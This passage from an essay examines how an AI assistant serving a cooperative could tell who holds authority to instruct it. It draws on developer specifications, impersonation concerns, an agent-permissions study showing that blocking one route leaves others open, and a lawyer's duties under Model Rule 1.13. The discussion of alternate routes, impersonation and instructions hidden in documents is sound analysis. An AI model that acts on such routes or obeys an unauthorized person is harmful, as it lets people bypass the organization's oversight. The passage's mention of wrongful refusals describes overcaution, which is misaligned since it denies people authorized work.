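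Shariff proposes scoring the gap between documented authority and authority in practice. An organization would compare its logs with emails about the same decisions, study who meets and writes to whom, and ask staff whom they would consult about a borderline case. He has not yet tested the method, and he invented the company in his example "for expository purposes", along with the scores in his sample record. The example shows how records could mislead an AI agent, but not how often they do.

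If we agree with him about the danger, one option is for the assistant to follow the records in every case. This is predictable and easy to audit, but the results are sometimes absurd. If a company's handbook leaves the choice of suppliers to a committee that last met ten years ago, every order would be held up because the committee no longer meets.

The assistant could instead infer who has authority from how people behave. This is risky because behavior can reflect influence as well as authority. If the assistant read the delegates' messages, it might conclude that it should obey the retired developer, and so give him a power over the cooperative's signature that no member had granted him.

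An assistant that inferred who has authority from how people behave would also be easy to manipulate. Anyone who wanted more power would only have to get a few colleagues to copy him into their emails and ask for his approval. Once the assistant started to obey him, its obedience would add to the behavior that seemed to justify obeying him.

A better policy is for the assistant to treat evidence about practice as a reason to stop, but rarely as a reason to act. If the minutes name one manager and everybody writes to another, the assistant should ask the board which is right and get the record corrected, rather than sign for the one who gets the letters. Similarly, in Shariff's own design, an agent that finds a large gap between the record and the practice has a reason to refer the matter to a human. The assistant could still follow a long and open practice in small, reversible matters. For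 example, it can order printer paper from the supplier that the finance director has always used, and mention that the handbook needs updating.

Under this policy, the cooperative may lose a buyer while the assistant waits for the board, even though a shrewd clerk would have known that the new manager was in charge. When the cooperative is selling a field, losing a buyer is usually less serious than making an unauthorized sale, because it can find another buyer more easily than it can get the land back. A hospital may need blood before a delegate answers the phone, so it should say in advance who may decide in an emergency.

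Someone also has to keep the record of who may instruct the assistant. Shariff argues that power struggles continue in organizations that use AI agents, but shift to who controls the agents' goals and permissions. If the cooperative's manager sets up the assistant and keeps the record, the assistant checks people's authority against something she wrote. The board could reduce the problem by having the secretary keep the record and accepting changes only if they cite the minutes. If two rival boards each produced minutes, as the two at Venezuela's central bank could have done, these precautions would not help, and the assistant should sign nothing until the members or a court had settled the dispute.

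### What developers tell their models

Many organizations will rely on general-purpose models, whose developers have published documents about whose instructions the models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions can come from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users, and each instruction has an authority level. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer and user. By default, quoted or attached text has no authority, so an instruction hidden in the farmer's contract should count only as information.

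The levels rank sources of instructions, not positions in an organization. If the manager, a delegate and a visitor all typed into the same chat window, they would all be users. The cooperative could get round this by building the product itself and stating in the developer's instructions that only the manager may ask for a signature, and only under a resolution in the minutes.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) recognizes three main kinds of principal for its Claude models: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. An operator can tell Claude which users have authority over what, so that one person might direct a project's design and another its budget. Anthropic compares this to how complex human organizations work. If an approval comes through another AI agent that lacked the authority to give it, Anthropic wants Claude to treat it as a report that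 approval was given. It also wants Claude to confirm consequential approvals against other information.

Anthropic applies a similar idea to itself in *Claude's Constitution*. In the section on principals, the company says that its decisions are those it reaches through its official processes for legitimate decision-making. An engineer who writes to Claude on Anthropic's behalf therefore does not settle what Anthropic wants just by working there. Anthropic also says that supporting human oversight does not mean doing whatever individual users say, and that Claude should not undermine checks on AI systems by "appropriately sanctioned humans."

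This is close to Tuomela's view of operative members, because in both cases authority comes from a position and a procedure. But the model still needs to recognize who holds the position. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on LessWrong, questions whether Anthropic has made it too easy to impersonate one of its developers. The commentator thinks a missing system prompt (the instructions an operator normally supplies in advance) is a good sign that no vulnerable member of the public is involved, but a poor sign that the person works for Anthropic. Anybody with a programmer's account can leave the prompt out.

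Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. There are also reasons to expect mistakes in groups. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one person that ended up involving several. They note that the standard conversation format gives all human input a single "user" role, and that companies usually train models to satisfy one user at a time. One risk they report is that an assistant may take something another person said as an instruction from its own user. At a board meeting, it could mistake a delegate's suggestion for the manager's order.

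### What the tests have measured

The closest measurements concern what AI agents can do under different settings. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three programs that write and run code, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations. It lists 599 outcomes that involve some exercise of authority, such as deleting a file outside the program's own folder or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, it identifies the smallest set of participants, human or AI, that could bring it about together.

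The names of the settings were a poor guide to the results. One might expect Codex's "Full Access" mode to let it do far more than the mode in which it asks for approval. In fact it could bring about 599 outcomes instead of 597. The difference was in who had to take part:

| Codex setting | Outcomes possible | Outcomes the AI assistant can bring about alone | Average number of participants needed |
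|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user for approval | 597 | 318 | (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 ≈ 1.47 |
| Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1 |

A third Codex setting had the same figures as the one that asks for approval, but the second participant was another AI model instead of the user. OpenCode's planning mode stopped the program from editing files in the ordinary way, but it could still change them by running commands, and it could bring about the same 537 outcomes as the software-building mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removed the ability to run commands, and only 76 outcomes remained possible.

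The results matter to the cooperative because they show that restricting one route does little if another stays open. Even if the board requires its own resolution before anyone uses the signature service, the manager may be able to sell the field without the delegates if the assistant can also log in to the farmer's website and click "accept".

These tests do not show whether a model can tell an authorized person from an unauthorized one. A suitable test would give the model the same instruction from a manager with a valid resolution, a manager whose authority had expired, a delegate with no power to sign, and a stranger using the manager's name. It would have to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful signatures, since a model could avoid every wrongful signature by never signing anything. It should also vary the quality of the records, because a model that does well with perfect minutes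 may do badly with the minutes most organizations keep.

### A lawyer whose client is an organization

Lawyers have much longer experience with clients who can speak only through other people. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, which US states adapt into binding rules for their lawyers. Under Model Rule 1.13, a lawyer for an organization represents the organization itself, which acts through its "duly authorized constituents", such as its directors and officers. A chief executive who hires and instructs the lawyer does not become the client by doing so.

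According to the official comments on the rule, the lawyer must still ordinarily accept the decisions that constituents make for the organization, even if she doubts that they are wise. But if she knows that someone in the organization is violating a legal obligation to it, or breaking the law in a way that others might attribute to it, or plans to do either, and this is likely to cause the organization substantial injury, she must do what its best interests reasonably require. Unless she reasonably believes it unnecessary, she must refer the matter to a higher authority in the organization, and if need be to the highest one that can act for it, which is usually the board.

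Suppose the cooperative's manager tells its lawyer to draw up a contract selling the field to her brother for £100,000, and the lawyer learns that the manager has hidden the relationship from the board. The lawyer should take the matter to the delegates rather than decide it herself or obey the manager, who is not the client. If the board itself had chosen a low price so that a local school could have the land, the lawyer could say that she thought it a poor bargain and then draw up the contract.

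Much of this suits the cooperative's assistant. It works for the cooperative, which instructs it partly through the manager. It shouldn't block an authorized sale just because it expects land prices to rise, but it should tell the board about the brother. Lawyers must also make clear whom they represent when the organization's interests conflict with those of the person they are dealing with. The assistant could do the same by telling the manager, before she confides in it, that it works for the cooperative and may have to inform the board.

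The rule is less help in identifying the "duly authorized" constituents. A lawyer has to work out who they are from the law, the organization's documents and her own inquiries. An assistant would still need to make the six checks before it could apply the rule.

Whether an assistant should refer a problem to the board also depends on who its client is. A lawyer normally has an agreement with the organization, but the manager might be using an assistant that she pays for herself, or one that a software company sells to hundreds of cooperatives. In the second case the software company is the operator in Anthropic's sense, but it has no right to decide what happens to the field. The contract for the assistant should therefore name the cooperative as its client and the board as the body to which it refers problems. Without this, an assistant that wrote to the board about its user's private plans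 might be betraying her confidence instead of protecting its client.

Another difficulty is that the assistant may know less than a lawyer would. A lawyer's duty to refer a matter applies to what she knows, though she can't ignore the obvious. She can ask colleagues, judge the manager's tone and remember last year's quarrel. The assistant may have only a chain of emails and can't tell whether the delegates discussed the brother in person. It should probably refer doubtful cases more readily than a lawyer would, but as questions rather than accusations, such as "The buyer's director has the same surname as the manager. Has the board considered this?" Even so, a board that gets forty such questions a week will soon stop reading them and miss the one that matters.

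Someone who gets in trouble for reporting a problem may lose the power to report it. Under Model Rule 1.13, a lawyer who reasonably believes she was dismissed for taking a matter to a higher authority in the organization must do what is necessary to ensure that the highest authority learns of her dismissal. The assistant can't do anything comparable if the manager can switch it off or delete its messages, so the cooperative would have to arrange for the secretary to receive a copy of each refusal and referral automatically.

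The rule fits worst when the board itself is at fault. If the highest authority insists on a clear violation of the law, and the lawyer reasonably believes that substantial injury to the organization is reasonably certain, she may reveal confidential information to outsiders as far as necessary to prevent the injury. Anthropic's constitution instead tells Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet and mistakes could do serious harm. That seems right for an assistant that knows the cooperative only through its mailbox. If the delegates insisted on an unlawful sale, the assistant could still refuse to use the signature, and they would have to sign the contract themselves.
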